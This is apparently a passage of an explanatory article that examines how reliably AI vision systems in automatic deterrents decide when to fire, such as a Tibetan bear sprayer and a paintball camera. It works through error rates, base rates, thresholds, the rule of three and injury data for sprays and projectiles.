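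Raising T corrects overconfidence. With T = 2, the bear's score in the example drops from 0.84 to 0.63, but bear still ranks first. Dussert and colleagues found that using one temperature for all three collections reduced the calibration error by an average of 38%. Finding the right temperature requires labelled pictures, though, and a maker who calibrates a device in one valley can't be sure that the correction will work in the next. According to the survey *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), calibration often fails when conditions change, and wrong detections may then get high scores.

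Detectors that search for whatever a user types are also sensitive to wording. In *Does Your VFM Speak Plant?* (2026), the same object could score 0.78 with one prompt and 0.15 with another. An owner who changed "bear" to "large brown bear" might therefore change when the sprayer fires.

Calibration also does not help when the detector misses a person or animal, because a missed object has no score (*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, 2025). *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) adds that object detectors give no probability that an area is empty. So when the detector draws no box around a person, a device with the rule "do not spray if a person is in view" has no measure of how likely it is that nobody is there.

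### The bear sprayer on the Tibetan Plateau

The most detailed published test of an automatic bear sprayer comes from Zadoi County in Qinghai Province, China. *Intelligent bear deterrence system based on computer vision* (Chen, Fei and colleagues, 2025; final version in Ursus, April 2026) describes a solar-powered device built from parts costing about 470 yuan ($66). A small board runs a single-stage detector on a continuous video stream. If the detector finds a bear, a nozzle sprays for one second. The device recognises a bear at up to about 10 metres and the spray reaches about 13, so any bear it recognises is in range.

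Because everything runs on the board, the device does not have to wait for a cloud service as AIBeS does. It sprays within 0.2 seconds of detection, so a person it mistook for a bear would have no time to step aside.

The team trained the model on 80% of a set of 1,243 images and checked it on the remaining 20%, the validation set. The study lists these numbers of images and rates of confusion with bears:

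| Class | Images listed | Mistaken for a bear |
|---|---|---|
| Tibetan mastiff | 160 | 6.40% |
| Yak | 150 | 5.11% |
| Car | 100 | 2.07% |
| Motorcycle | 125 | 2.04% |
| Human | 145 | 1.76% |
| Tibetan antelope | 80 | 0.12% |
| Cat | 140 | 0.08% |

Large dogs and yaks are plausible mistakes, since both can be dark, shaggy and about the right shape. Cars caused more confusion than cats, which is more surprising. The model may respond partly to bulk or darkness, but the sample is too small to tell.

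Chen and colleagues define these rates as the percentage of non-bear instances that the model identified as bears, but the 1.76% for humans cannot be such a percentage. An even split would leave about 29 human images for validation, and no whole number of mistakes among 29 images, or among all 145, gives 1.76%. The smallest set that could produce it is 170 images with three mistakes. The rate for cats would need at least 1,177 cat images. The rates may instead be something else, such as average scores. The image counts don't fit either. Together with the 795 bears they add up to 1,695, perhaps because some pictures show more than one thing.

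Even if the model made no mistakes on 29 pictures of people, its true error rate on people could be as high as about 10%. The validation result therefore offers little assurance about people, and even a true error rate of 1.76% might be too high in a busy place.

For bears, the study reports a recall of 93.6% and an F1 score of 94.7%. F1 is 2PR / (P + R), where P is precision and R is recall, so precision must have been about 96%. But nearly half of the labelled bodies were bears. Precision would be much lower at a house where dogs and yaks pass every day and a bear comes once a week.

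The team also ran 100 activation tests outdoors, by day and night, and reports that the spray triggered with 97.2% accuracy. Exactly 100 results can't produce that percentage. If some tests included several approaches, the total could have been higher, such as 104 correct out of 107. The study doesn't give the count.

It also doesn't break the result down by class. The abstract mentions simulated approaches by bears, but the methods list only a person, a mastiff, a yak, a goat and a motorcycle as simulated targets, plus any wild animals that happened to appear. If few bears came, the device rightly did nothing in most of the correct outcomes. Without the breakdown, readers can't tell whether all, some or none of the two or three failures were people sprayed by mistake.

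Three units then operated on their own near a landfill and herders' homes. The study reports 30 consecutive days of operation, but the dates it gives, 16 May to 25 June 2023, span 41 days. One unit, beside a water channel in a village, sprayed three bears, two of them at night, and all three retreated immediately. The team saw no false discharges.

That last result doesn't show whether the device would spray people by mistake, because the monitoring camera recorded nobody during the trial. This is surprising for a village, especially since the trial overlapped with the activation tests, some of which used people. The camera may have been off during those tests. Chen and colleagues intended the device mainly for the season when herders move away and few people are about, so the setting was realistic for that use but is a poor guide to an inhabited village. The study also doesn't report how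 many dogs and yaks passed. The device stores no pictures and logs only bear detections, so its records wouldn't show a bear that it missed.

The team also acknowledges that the model may have learned to associate night with bears. More than 100 of the bear images were infrared, while the pictures of other classes came mostly from daytime, so a grey infrared picture was a strong clue to a bear during training. The two bears sprayed at night don't rule this out, since a model that labelled every large shape in the dark a bear would have triggered the spray for them too. Testing the model on night pictures of people, dogs and yaks would show whether it makes this mistake, and the team plans to collect more night images of other species.

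The trial shows that a very cheap device can recognise some bears and spray them without a network connection, and that three bears ran away. It is still unknown how often the device would spray a person.

### New sites

The Tibetan validation images came from the same collection as the training images, so the test was easy. A fixed wildlife camera photographs the same bushes thousands of times. If foxes often pass one camera, a model can learn to associate its bushes with foxes, and it will score well on other pictures from that camera. That association doesn't help at a new site with different bushes. Such a change of site is a common form of distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in training and those in use.

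*Standing on Open Shoulders* (Fergus, 2026) cites an older study of Canadian wildlife pictures in which the best model was right 95.6% of the time at its training sites and 68.7% of the time at new ones. Many published figures cover only training sites. The British wildlife detector in *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (Fergus, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) reached a precision of 98.8% and a recall of 96.5% on pictures from the same pool of sites and cameras as its training data. Its developers acknowledge this and leave testing at new sites to future work.

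A later comparison indicates that such results can fall. In *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure*, Fergus (2026) tested four models on 31,131 pictures from Kenya, Namibia and Malawi, none of which were in the training data for the three regional models.

| Model | Found an animal | Named the species correctly |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFaune-SSA (detector plus regional classifier) | 98.4% | 90.1% |
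| SpeciesNet (detector plus global classifier) | 97.7% | 53.0% |
| YOLOv10x (single-stage, regional) | 76.6% | 55.6% |
| YOLO26x (single-stage, regional) | 75.5% | 54.7% |

The single-stage models, the same general type as the Tibetan device's, found nothing in about a quarter of the pictures. Their design explains only part of the gap between them and DeepFaune-SSA. Fergus attributes the gap to design because they were trained on the same regional pictures as DeepFaune-SSA, but the detector in DeepFaune-SSA had already been trained on millions of pictures from many other projects, which included far more kinds of background.

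SpeciesNet usually found the animal but often gave it only a broad label such as "mammal". Such a label is useless for an alert about elephants, but it could be an advantage for a sprayer if the device treats "mammal" as a reason not to fire.

The more accurate design is slower. On a processor set up to resemble a laptop's, DeepFaune-SSA took an average of 3.2 seconds per picture and YOLO26x took 0.85. A walking bear covers nearly 5 metres in 3.2 seconds. A powerful graphics card reduced the time to 0.11 seconds, but such a card costs many times as much as the whole Tibetan device.

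People already use the weaker design to operate equipment. Since September 2026, a project in Kenya has used three cameras and YOLO26x to reduce conflict with elephants. An elephant alert opens a valve on the water supply to a shared well, so a mistake may waste water. Fergus suggests that the project could switch to DeepFaune-SSA.

The farm drone built by Temesgen and colleagues is a more extreme case of mismatch. It is meant to protect a Minnesota vegetable farm from white-tailed deer, but its model was trained on pictures of barasingha, a South Asian deer. The team claims a detection accuracy of 92%, but its own table gives a best F1 score of 0.69. That score also came from barasingha pictures, so how well the model recognises white-tailed deer is unknown.

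In the Canadian study, classes with fewer than 500 training pictures had an average recall of only 75%, with wide variation between them. Newer models can need fewer pictures per class because they start with general visual knowledge from enormous picture collections. When Fergus adapted one of them to British wildlife, about 150 pictures per class worked nearly as well as ten times that number when tested on independent pictures. The Tibetan team had a similar number of human images, 145, but its model had to fit on a low-power board, so the team could not start from such a large model.

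### Darkness, distance and obstruction

Santoro, Gutiérrez‐Zapata and colleagues (2025) compared AI classifiers with volunteers in *Essential tools but overlooked bias* and found that both were worse at identifying animals in night pictures. They warn that errors with rare or nocturnal species can seriously distort wildlife surveys. At the African sites, DeepFaune-SSA's most frequent mistakes were confusing similar animals, often in night-time infrared images. For example, it labelled 90 spotted hyenas as jackals and 76 aardvarks as giant pangolins.

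In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) set a road-camera detector's threshold on clear daytime pictures, allowing it to miss an average of 20% of the objects in a picture. At night, the same threshold missed 28% to 36%. Accepting much weaker detections brought the figure back to 20% but produced between 43 and 117 false alarms per picture. Those counts don't apply to a garden sprayer, because street scenes contain far more objects, but a sprayer's threshold chosen in daylight will probably also perform differently after dark.

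A body fills fewer pixels the farther it is from the camera. The Tibetan device's camera has a 90-degree horizontal field of view, so at 10 metres it captures a scene 20 metres wide. If the device shrinks the picture to 224 pixels across, as the team did in training, a standing adult at that distance is roughly 25 pixels tall and 6 wide, and a crouching adult is about 15 pixels tall. So few pixels can show little detail of hands, a face or the gap between two legs.

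Branches, fences and tall grass also hide parts of the body. The British detector missed only 0.17% of animals and objects in its test, mainly those that were distant, partly hidden or seen at night. An overall miss rate measured on clear, close-up pictures is therefore a poor guide to how often a detector will miss a person behind an orchard tree at dusk.

### Animal, person or vehicle

Many wildlife projects first sort pictures by whether they show an animal, a person, a vehicle or nothing. The free model MegaDetector does this without identifying the species, and saves researchers from looking through thousands of empty pictures. DeepFaune-SSA and SpeciesNet both use versions of it as their detector. A sprayer could use MegaDetector as a safeguard by not firing whenever the model detects a person.

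How well this would work depends on the model's recall for people. *Use of object detection in camera trap image identification* (Fennell, 2022) reported 99% precision and 95% recall for people in a study of outdoor recreation in British Columbia. This is excellent for sorting pictures, but one miss in 20 is a lot for a safeguard. Taking several pictures helps only if the model doesn't miss the same half-hidden person in all of them. Newer versions may do better, as Dussert and colleagues considered a later one almost perfect on people and vehicles.

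That confidence led them to train their species classifiers on animals alone, and Fergus did the same with DeepFaune-SSA. This is sensible for wildlife surveys but hazardous for a device with a deterrent. If the detector labels a crawling child "animal", it passes the cropped picture to a classifier that has no class for people and can only return an animal. Adding people to the classifier's training data would give the system another chance to catch the mistake.

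### People missing from the training pictures

Most pictures of people in training sets show adults standing or walking. A person who is crouching, crawling or lying down has a different outline. A wheelchair hides the legs and adds wheels, so a model might label the person "vehicle" or detect nothing. A rain poncho or heavy sheepskin coat hides the waist and arms, and the rounded shape looks more like a bear's from behind in poor light.

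Average error rates can hide such problems. If a model is tested on 1,000 people, 20 of them crouching, and fails on 10 of the crouching people and 5 of the others, its overall error rate is 1.5%, but its error rate for crouching people is 50%. Chen and colleagues give one figure for all humans, and the British detector has one "Person" class with 1,809 labelled examples. Neither result shows how well the model recognises a child or someone in a wheelchair.

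Researchers testing pedestrian detectors for cars have found that the detectors tend to miss children more often than adults. Size is one likely reason, since a child one metre tall takes up no more of the image's height than an adult crouching at the same distance. Children are also less common in many training sets, and they move and bend in ways that adults seldom do.

The evidence on skin tone is less consistent. Some tests of pedestrian detectors found that they performed worse on people with darker skin, while others found little overall difference. The type of camera should matter. In visible light, dark skin or dark clothing can blend into a dark background. Near-infrared images show less contrast between skin tones, because melanin absorbs less near-infrared than visible light. Some black fabrics can also look pale in them. Thermal cameras detect heat, so skin tone should make almost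 no direct difference, but thick clothing hides much of the body's warmth. Even when the camera reduces differences in skin tone, a model can still do worse on any group that is under-represented in its training images.

The effect of missing a person depends on the device. Eve would not fire at someone it hadn't detected. A bear sprayer that relies on person detection as a safeguard could spray an undetected child who is standing beside a bear or whom another part of the software has labelled a bear. With such a sprayer, groups of people whom the detector misses more often would be less protected.

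### Recognising faces outdoors

Eve Pro has to identify people as well as detect them, which requires face recognition. The software finds the face, rotates and scales it to a standard position, and converts it into a list of numbers. It then compares this list with the stored lists for the household and treats the face as known if the closest one is similar enough. The similarity score, like a detector's score, isn't a probability.

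If the software requires less similarity to declare a match, it should mistake fewer residents for strangers but more strangers for residents. Registering more people also makes a stranger more likely to resemble one of them.

The farther a face is from the camera, the less detail there is for the comparison, and the loss is quick. If a camera has 1,920 pixels across a 90-degree view, a face 15 centimetres wide spans about 29 pixels at 5 metres, 14 at 10 metres and 5 at 30 metres, the range that PaintCam claims for Eve. Many recognition models use face images 112 pixels wide. Software can enlarge a small face to that size, but it can't recover features the camera never recorded. With twice as many pixels across the view, the face would still span only about 10 at 30 metres. A lens with a narrower view would help more, but the camera would cover less of the garden.

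In the dark, a camera needs a longer exposure to gather light, which blurs moving people. An exposure of a fifteenth of a second blurs a person walking across the view at 1.5 metres per second by 10 centimetres, two thirds of the width of the face. An infrared lamp permits a shorter exposure, but a face at 10 metres receives only a quarter of the light it would receive at 5 metres. Faces also look different in infrared, which makes them harder to match with colour photographs that the owner registered indoors.

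Sometimes the system has no face to compare, because people come home in hoods, scarves or motorcycle helmets, look down at their phones, or walk backwards while pulling a bin. If it treats everyone without a recognisable face as a stranger, a resident must look up before the countdown ends to avoid setting off the deterrent. Error rates in face recognition also vary with age, sex and ethnic origin, by amounts that differ between products. Children are particularly difficult to recognise because their faces change as they grow, so a photograph registered two years ago may no longer match.

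## Deciding when the evidence is good enough to act

After the software labels a passing person or animal, the device needs a rule for whether to fire. The simplest rule is to fire at everything labelled "bear" or "stranger". Where bears or strangers are rare, most of these discharges will be wrong, even if the software seldom makes a mistake.

### Rare targets

Suppose a village installs the Tibetan bear sprayer beside a busy path, where people pass 1,000 times a month and bears pass three times. Both traffic figures are assumptions. Chen and colleagues report a recall of 93.6% for bears and a 1.76% rate of confusing humans with bears, though the origin of the second figure is doubtful. At those rates, the expected monthly totals are:

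- People sprayed: 1,000 × 0.0176 = 17.6
- Bears sprayed: 3 × 0.936 = 2.8

The device therefore sprays about 18 people and 3 bears. Only 14% of its discharges hit a bear, although the software handles more than 98% of the people correctly. Dogs and livestock lower that share further. If mastiffs and yaks each pass 300 times a month, the device would also spray about 19 mastiffs and 15 yaks at the published rates, and only one discharge in 20 would hit a bear.

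The same calculation is easier to adapt to other sites in the form of odds:

odds that a discharge hits a target = (target passes / non-target passes) × (recall / false-discharge rate)

For bears and people, the second bracket is 93.6 / 1.76, or about 53. A "bear" label therefore multiplies the odds of a bear by about 53, but this raises them only from 3 to 1,000 to about 1 to 6. For half the discharges to hit bears, the error rate for people would have to fall to 0.28%, and for 95% to hit bears, it would have to fall to about 1 in 6,800.

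The sprayer looks much better in the season the team designed it for, when most herders are away. With 20 human passes a month instead of 1,000, it would spray about one person every three months, and 89% of its discharges would hit bears.

A paintball camera in a suburban garden has the opposite problem, with many animals and very few intruders. Cats, foxes and dogs might pass 20 times a day, or 7,300 times a year, and one burglar might come in the same year. PaintCam publishes no error rates, but if its software labelled 1% of the passing animals as people and recognised a burglar 95% of the time, the camera would shoot animals 73 times a year and probably shoot the burglar once. About 1.3% of its shots would then be aimed at a burglar.

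Most of the animals detected by a system meant for bears can be other species. *国営越後丘陵公園におけるデジタル技術を活用したクマ侵入対策システムの導入について* (2022), by Sasaoka, Hosoi and Adachi, reports that 32 bear cameras at Echigo Hillside Park, in Niigata Prefecture, photographed 6,539 animals between 17 June and 3 December 2021, counting repeat visits. Nine were bears and 3,381 were raccoon dogs. According to Polar Bears International's *Bear-dar Prevents a Surprise Encounter with Polar Bears* (2026), a radar meant to warn people of polar bears at a weather station in the Canadian Arctic had mostly detected Arctic wolves before its first confirmed bear.

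### A threshold for each deterrent

How sure a device should be before it fires depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let p be the probability that the body is a target, L_w the loss from a false discharge and L_m the loss from a missed target. If the device fires, the expected loss is (1 − p) × L_w. If it holds fire, the expected loss is p × L_m. Firing is the better choice when

(1 − p) × L_w < p × L_m

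which rearranges to

p > L_w / (L_w + L_m)

The two losses need a common unit, but only their ratio affects the threshold. Suppose missing an intruder is a loss of 20 units and startling an innocent visitor with a recorded voice is a loss of 1. The threshold for the voice is then 1 / 21, or 4.8%. A paintball can hit the visitor in the eye, so suppose a wrong shot is a loss of 1,000 units on average. The threshold for the gun is then 1,000 / 1,020, or 98%. These losses are judgements, and other people would choose different ones, but a loss of only 200 units for a wrong shot would still give a threshold of 91%.

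A device with both deterrents therefore needs a separate threshold for each. A shared threshold low enough for the voice could let the gun fire at people who were 95% likely to be innocent, while one high enough for the gun would keep the voice silent for many real burglars.

On the Tibetan path, a "bear" label means a 14% chance of a bear if people are the only other traffic. At the losses assumed above, that would justify a recorded voice. It would justify the spray only if missing a bear were more than about six times as bad as spraying a person. L_m is an average over all the bears that the device misses, so the risk of death, which would lead some people to accept that ratio, is only part of it. Chen and colleagues describe livestock losses and property damage as frequent results of encounters, and injuries and deaths as occasional ones. Spraying a person isn't a minor loss either, since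 the accidental release in the Nagoya post office put five people in hospital.

L_m should also include only the harm that firing would have prevented. If a voice warning drives away half of intruders, its L_m falls from 20 to 10 and its threshold rises to 9%. If the local bears have learned to ignore a siren, L_m is zero and the siren is not worth sounding. The formula also assigns no harm to a correct discharge, which is wrong when the target is a person.

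Using a single L_w also hides how much worse it is to spray a person than a boar. Suppose the loss is 1,000 for wrongly spraying a person, 1 for wrongly spraying a boar, and 20 for failing to spray a bear. If a detection is 90% likely to be a bear and 10% likely to be a boar, spraying has an expected loss of 0.1 and not spraying has an expected loss of 18. If the other 10% is a person, the expected loss from spraying rises to 100, while the loss from not spraying is still 18. A device that checks only its "bear" score treats both cases the same, because that score is 90% each time, even though spraying is the better choice only in the first.

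The formula requires the actual probability at the site, which a detector's score seldom gives. Even a well-calibrated score is accurate only for a particular mix of subjects. The Tibetan images contained 795 labelled bears and 900 other labelled subjects. On the path in the example, there are 3 bears for every 1,000 people, so bears are about 294 times rarer relative to everything else. A calibrated score of 0.98 means odds of 49 to 1 in the images. Dividing by 294 gives odds of about 1 to 6 on the path, or a 14% probability of a bear. A 98% probability there would require a score above 0.9999, and a few hundred validation pictures are too few to verify such a score.

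### Several frames, several sensors

The 1.76% figure appears to be a rate per picture, but the Tibetan device captures video at about 30 frames a second. Someone who spends ten seconds in view appears in about 300 frames. If the software checked every frame and its errors were independent, the chance of at least one "bear" label would be 1 − (1 − 0.0176)³⁰⁰, or 99.5%. If it mislabelled the same 1.76% of people in every frame and never anyone else, the chance would stay at 1.76%. The true value lies between these, so 18 people a month is the best case.

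An obvious remedy is to fire only when the software detects a bear in several frames. The table shows how well this could work on the same path if the device checks each passing person or animal once and has to detect a bear in every frame of that check. The two middle columns differ only in their assumption about errors. In the first, all errors are independent. In the second, half of them come from people the software mistakes for a bear in every frame, perhaps because they are stooping in a dark coat.

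| Frames that must agree | People sprayed, errors independent | People sprayed, half the errors persistent | Bears sprayed, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.6 | 17.6 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 8.9 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 0.005 | 8.8 | 2.5 |

With independent errors, a second frame removes nearly the whole problem. With persistent errors, about nine people a month get sprayed however many frames the device checks, and each extra frame lets a few more bears through. (The last column assumes that missed bears are independent too.)

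Spacing the frames out helps because a person may straighten up or turn between them. The Tibetan device sprays within 0.2 seconds of detection. That is long enough to capture about six frames, but a stooping person hardly moves in that time. Waiting two seconds would give better evidence, but a bear walking at 1.5 metres per second would come 3 metres closer during the wait.

A second sensor adds more evidence than a second frame if it fails for different reasons. The chance that both sensors are wrong is the first sensor's error rate multiplied by the second's error rate in cases where the first is wrong. If each mislabels 1% of people, both are wrong for 1 person in 10,000 when their errors are unrelated, but for 30 in 10,000 when the second is wrong in 30% of the cases where the first is. Identical cameras on one post will often fail together, as will two models trained on the same images.

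A trial in Inabe, a city in central Japan, combined two different types of sensor, laser scanners and cameras, to keep monkeys off farmland. *Wi-Fi 7/HaLowとLiDARセンサー、カメラ、Edge AIを活用した撃退機能付き害獣検知システムの実現* (2026), a report by the cable-television research body 日本ケーブルラボ, describes the system. The laser scanners cover the fields out to about 60 metres. Their software measures the height and size of anything that moves, filters out people and vehicles, and sends residents an advisory if animals remain. The system uses lights and sounds only after a camera within about 20 metres identifies a monkey. A crouching child might pass the size filter, but would trigger the lights and sounds only if the camera software also mistook the child for a monkey.

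The project aimed for 70% detection with the lasers and 80% with the cameras. If the alarm required both sensors to detect a monkey and their misses were independent, it would sound for 56% of monkeys. The sensors also share some weaknesses. The planners set the laser target with growing crops in mind because crops can hide an animal, and tall plants would block a camera's view too. For lights and sounds, a modest detection rate and some false alarms may be acceptable within limits. The project planned to ask residents whether they could tolerate the noise.

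### What a trial without errors proves

Makers like to report that a trial produced no false discharges. How much this proves depends on how many non-targets passed. If the true error rate is p and the passes are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in n passes is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest error rate still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

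(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p this gives p ≈ 3 / n, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication in a series of more than 30 patients.

After 300 error-free passes, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is 1%. Showing with the same confidence that a device wrongly fires at fewer than 1 person in 10,000 takes about 30,000 error-free passes, or two and a half years at 1,000 passes a month. A single error raises the requirement to about 47,000 passes. The Tibetan field trial recorded no human passes, so it sets no upper bound on the error rate for people.

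Iwasaki and Yoshida (2005) restate the rule by saying that if an event did not occur among n patients, it is still quite possible for it to occur three times among the next n. A village sprayer that operated for 1,000 human passes without an incident could therefore spray three people during the next 1,000, even if the device had not changed.

The passes also have to be independent and varied. A thousand passes by one gardener in the same hat provide far less evidence than passes by 1,000 different people. Passes by 30,000 upright adults provide almost no evidence about crawling children, who need to be counted separately. Ten devices can collect passes ten times as fast as one, but pooling their results may hide a high error rate at one site. A software update can change the error rate, so passes from before the update may no longer be relevant.

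Treating the upper bound as the most likely error rate can mislead. Suppose one sprayer made no errors in 50 human passes and another made 5 in 1,000. The first has the higher upper bound, about 6% against 1%, but it may well be safer and just need more testing. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, compare the rule of three with Bayesian methods, which combine the trial results with a prior, a statement of what error rates were plausible beforehand. They warn that relying on upper bounds out of caution can backfire. Priors meant to be neutral don't solve the problem, because different ones can lead to conflicting conclusions. After 50 error-free passes, two common ones give average error rates of 1.9% and 1.0%. Winkler and colleagues therefore favour priors based on real information. For a bear sprayer, that could come from trials of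 similar detectors, if the new site resembles the old ones.

### Errors per picture, pass, alert or day

An error rate also depends on what the tester divides the errors by. For example, suppose a classifier had monitored the 2021 animal traffic at Echigo Hillside Park, recognised all nine bears, labelled 5% of the raccoon dogs as bears and made no other mistakes. It would have raised 169 false alerts in 170 days. Suppose also that each animal appeared in three pictures and that the classifier got only one of the three wrong whenever it made a mistake.

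| Errors divided by | Calculation | Reported error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures without a bear | 169 / 19,590 | 0.9% |
| Passes by other animals | 169 / 6,530 | 2.6% |
| Alerts sent | 169 / 178 | 95% |
| Days | 169 / 170 | about one a day |

A maker could truthfully advertise an error rate below 1% even if 19 of every 20 alerts sent to park staff were false, and staff might stop opening the alerts. The park's real software may have been worse, since Sasaoka and colleagues report that it very often labelled raccoon dogs, badgers and similar animals as bears, and that false e-mails became a frequent problem.

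The paper also measures the software's performance on real bears in two ways, by occasion for 2022 and by picture for the previous year. When the park began using the software in 2022, the software identified bears correctly on one of two occasions by day and one of three by night, or 40% overall. The paper lists six occasions on which cameras photographed a bear, so one is missing from the count. Staff also ran the previous year's bear pictures through the software, which recognised 6 of 7 colour pictures and 8 of 18 black-and-white ones, or 56% overall. The gap between 40% and 56% means little, because two successes in five are compatible with a true rate from 5% to 85%.

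In *After an AI bear alert, who handles checks and safety measures?*, Yokota (2026) points out that the number of bears that appeared is not the same as the number of pictures, occasions or alerts. He also notes that none of the material he examined measured whether injuries fell.

Other Japanese bear-camera figures have the same ambiguity. KDDI's 2026 result from Hokkaido was no confusion between bears and other animals in about 11,600 pictures, but many of those pictures could show the same animal. The 98.9% that the Hokkaido Regional Development Bureau reports for its park cameras could refer to all pictures, to pictures of bears or to "bear" labels. If it refers to all pictures, the system would make at least five or six errors a day, because it handles more than 500 pictures daily. The bureau also says it couldn't confirm how the system would perform when a bear entered the park, because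 none did during the trial.

New trials could avoid this by publishing the raw counts. According to 日本時事新聞, the ten trials that Japan's Environment Ministry chose in October 2026 will run at sites from Hokkaido to Kyoto and cover early detection, tracking and warnings to residents. In Yakumo, a town in Hokkaido, a trial with four cameras runs from 18 September to 30 November 2026. Yokota explains that the cameras take a picture when they sense movement and the software then determines whether an e-mail is sent. Staff who check only the e-mails can count false alerts but not bears in pictures that the software rejected.

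Bears that never trigger a camera are even harder to count. Endangered Landscapes' *AI for wildlife monitoring* reports a success rate of nearly 100% for a Romanian system that alerts staff to bears and wild boars, apart from a couple of large boars that it labelled as bears. But that rate excludes animals that walked behind the cameras or failed to trigger them. At Echigo Hillside Park, staff identified 6,157 of the animals photographed in 2021. None was a raccoon, although tracks and other signs on the ground showed that raccoons were there.

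## What deterrents do to the people and animals they hit

L_w, the loss from a false discharge, varies greatly between deterrents. A recorded voice briefly startles most people, while a projectile can blind them. Doctors have studied injuries from irritant spray and projectiles in some detail, partly because police forces use both. For the milder deterrents, the best guide is how light, sound and water affect bodies in general.

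### Voice and light

A recorded warning works only on someone who hears it, understands it and can obey. The voice is harmless at ordinary volume, but the danger comes from what follows it. With a device like PaintCam Eve, a deaf person, someone with dementia or a visitor who speaks another language may stand still through the whole countdown before the device fires at them.

A strobe light dazzles as well as startles. Dark-adapted eyes can take many minutes to recover their full sensitivity, so a person on garden steps or a deer beside a road may see badly after the light has gone off. The more serious risk is that the flashing triggers a seizure in someone with photosensitive epilepsy, which affects roughly one person in 4,000. Rates between about 3 and 30 flashes a second are the most dangerous, and the condition is most common in children and teenagers.

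### Sound

Sirens startle people and animals and can damage hearing at close range. In the open, the sound level falls by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, so a siren that produces 120 decibels at 1 metre produces about 100 at 10 metres. Under a widely used workplace guideline, the daily exposure limit is 15 minutes at 100 decibels but only about 9 seconds at 120. A short blast is therefore unlikely to damage the hearing of a visitor 10 metres away, but it could harm a child beside the loudspeaker.

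Some devices use very high-pitched sound. Many adults hear little above 15 to 17 kilohertz, and devices sold to drive teenagers away from shops rely on this. An owner who can't hear their device may not notice when it sounds at a baby in a pram. Dogs hear up to about 45 kilohertz and cats even higher, so pets next door can also hear an ultrasonic fox repeller.

### Water and lasers

A motion-activated garden sprinkler startles an animal and wets it. At mains pressure, the biggest dangers to people are slipping and getting cold. Newborn animals are more vulnerable. A fawn, for example, loses heat much faster when soaked. Higher-pressure jets, such as those from police water cannon, can knock adults over and have blinded people.

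Farmers use green lasers against birds, which tend to fly away from the moving spot. Aberystwyth University's *Robotic options for deterring birds* describes these lasers as silent, humane and highly effective, but it gives no data on eye injuries. The eye's lens focuses a beam onto a tiny spot on the retina, so light too weak to feel on the skin can still burn the eye. Blinking takes about a quarter of a second, which is fast enough to protect people from visible beams of up to 1 milliwatt, but many bird lasers are far more powerful.

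Misclassification matters most when the laser aims at individual birds. Aberystwyth University also describes a trial on a Taiwanese duck farm in which a camera picked out wild birds and two motors pointed the beam at them. The system rarely mistook a duck for a wild bird. If it mistook part of a person's head for a wild bird, it would point the laser at the head.

### Irritant spray

Pepper spray and bear spray contain capsaicin and related chemicals, which activate a heat receptor in nerve endings. The eyes clamp shut, the throat burns and the person coughs. The worst symptoms usually pass within about an hour. Other mammals have a similar receptor, which is why the spray works on bears, but the receptor in birds barely responds to capsaicin.

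*Health impacts of chemical irritants used for crowd control* (Haar, Iacopino and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 31 studies of tear gas and pepper spray from 11 countries. The studies covered 5,131 injured people, of whom two died and 58 suffered permanent disabilities. Neither death involved pepper spray. One man stopped breathing after someone fired tear gas inside his home, and the other died of a brain injury caused by a tear-gas projectile.

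In the review's list of studies, none of the 58 disabilities is linked to pepper spray alone either. Projectiles caused 18 of them, and 17 came from studies of tear gas. The other 23 were lasting breathing problems after protests in Turkey where police used both tear gas and pepper spray. Still, 6% of the 7,156 injuries attributed to pepper spray in the review were severe, meaning that they needed professional medical care.

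Most studies of irritants concern policing, but 3,671 of the injured people come from a single American series of poison-control cases in many settings. Nearly everyone in the review had sought help, so the 6% doesn't measure the risk to a person sprayed by a device. People with mild symptoms often don't call anyone, so the true share of severe injuries may be lower. *The most comprehensive study on crowd-control weapons to date documents severe harms* (2023), a press release from Physicians for Human Rights and INCLO, a network of civil liberties groups, reports that tear gas and other irritants have injured more than 119,000 people at protests since 2015, and describes its figures as minimum estimates.

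Children, older people and people with chronic illnesses face the greatest risk, according to a review by Haar and colleagues. The spray can narrow the airways of someone with asthma enough to cause an attack. A nozzle set for a bear on all fours also points at about face height for a small child or an adult picking fruit near the ground. Enclosed spaces make injuries worse, heat and humidity may aggravate skin irritation, and wind can carry the irritant to bystanders and nearby houses. One study in the review covered 294 bystanders injured by pepper grenades in India.

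On 1 July 2026, five people needed hospital treatment after a single can of spray was released inside a Nagoya post office. The Straits Times reports that a 22-year-old man set off the can and told police he had done so unintentionally. No automatic device was involved, and the cloud would have dispersed much faster in an orchard. However, an outdoor sprayer points its jet at whatever is in front of it. A typical can of bear spray holds at least 225 grams and empties in under ten seconds, so a one-second burst can release more than a small personal pepper spray contains.

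A person sprayed with an irritant can rinse their eyes and call for help, but a dog can only rub its face, and a cat that licks its fur spreads the irritant to its mouth. Temporary blindness is also dangerous for an animal near a road, a cliff or deep water.

### Paintballs and other projectiles

Projectile deterrents work through pain, but they can also crush tissue and break bones. A projectile that is small and fast enough can go through the skin. In *Death, injury and disability from kinetic impact projectiles in crowd-control settings*, Haar, Iacopino and colleagues reviewed 26 articles on rubber bullets, bean-bag rounds and similar projectiles. Of the 1,984 people in these articles, 53 died and 300 were permanently disabled. Strikes to the head and neck accounted for 49.1% of the deaths and 82.6% of the permanent disabilities.

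INCLO and Physicians for Human Rights' *Kinetic Impact Projectiles* (2022) continued the search up to 2021, bringing the totals to 4,174 people, 65 deaths and at least 1,245 permanent injuries. These figures come mostly from crowd policing and don't give a rate for paintballs. Of the 2,190 people added in the update, 1,669 were hit by metal birdshot that police fired in Kashmir, and metal projectiles caused all 12 added deaths.

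The number of people hit is also unknown. Pearl, Torbati and Geiderman (2021), in *Kinetic Projectile Injuries Treated During Civil Protests in Los Angeles*, described 14 patients who came to one hospital in 48 hours. Nobody can calculate a risk per shot from that count without knowing how many other people the projectiles hit.

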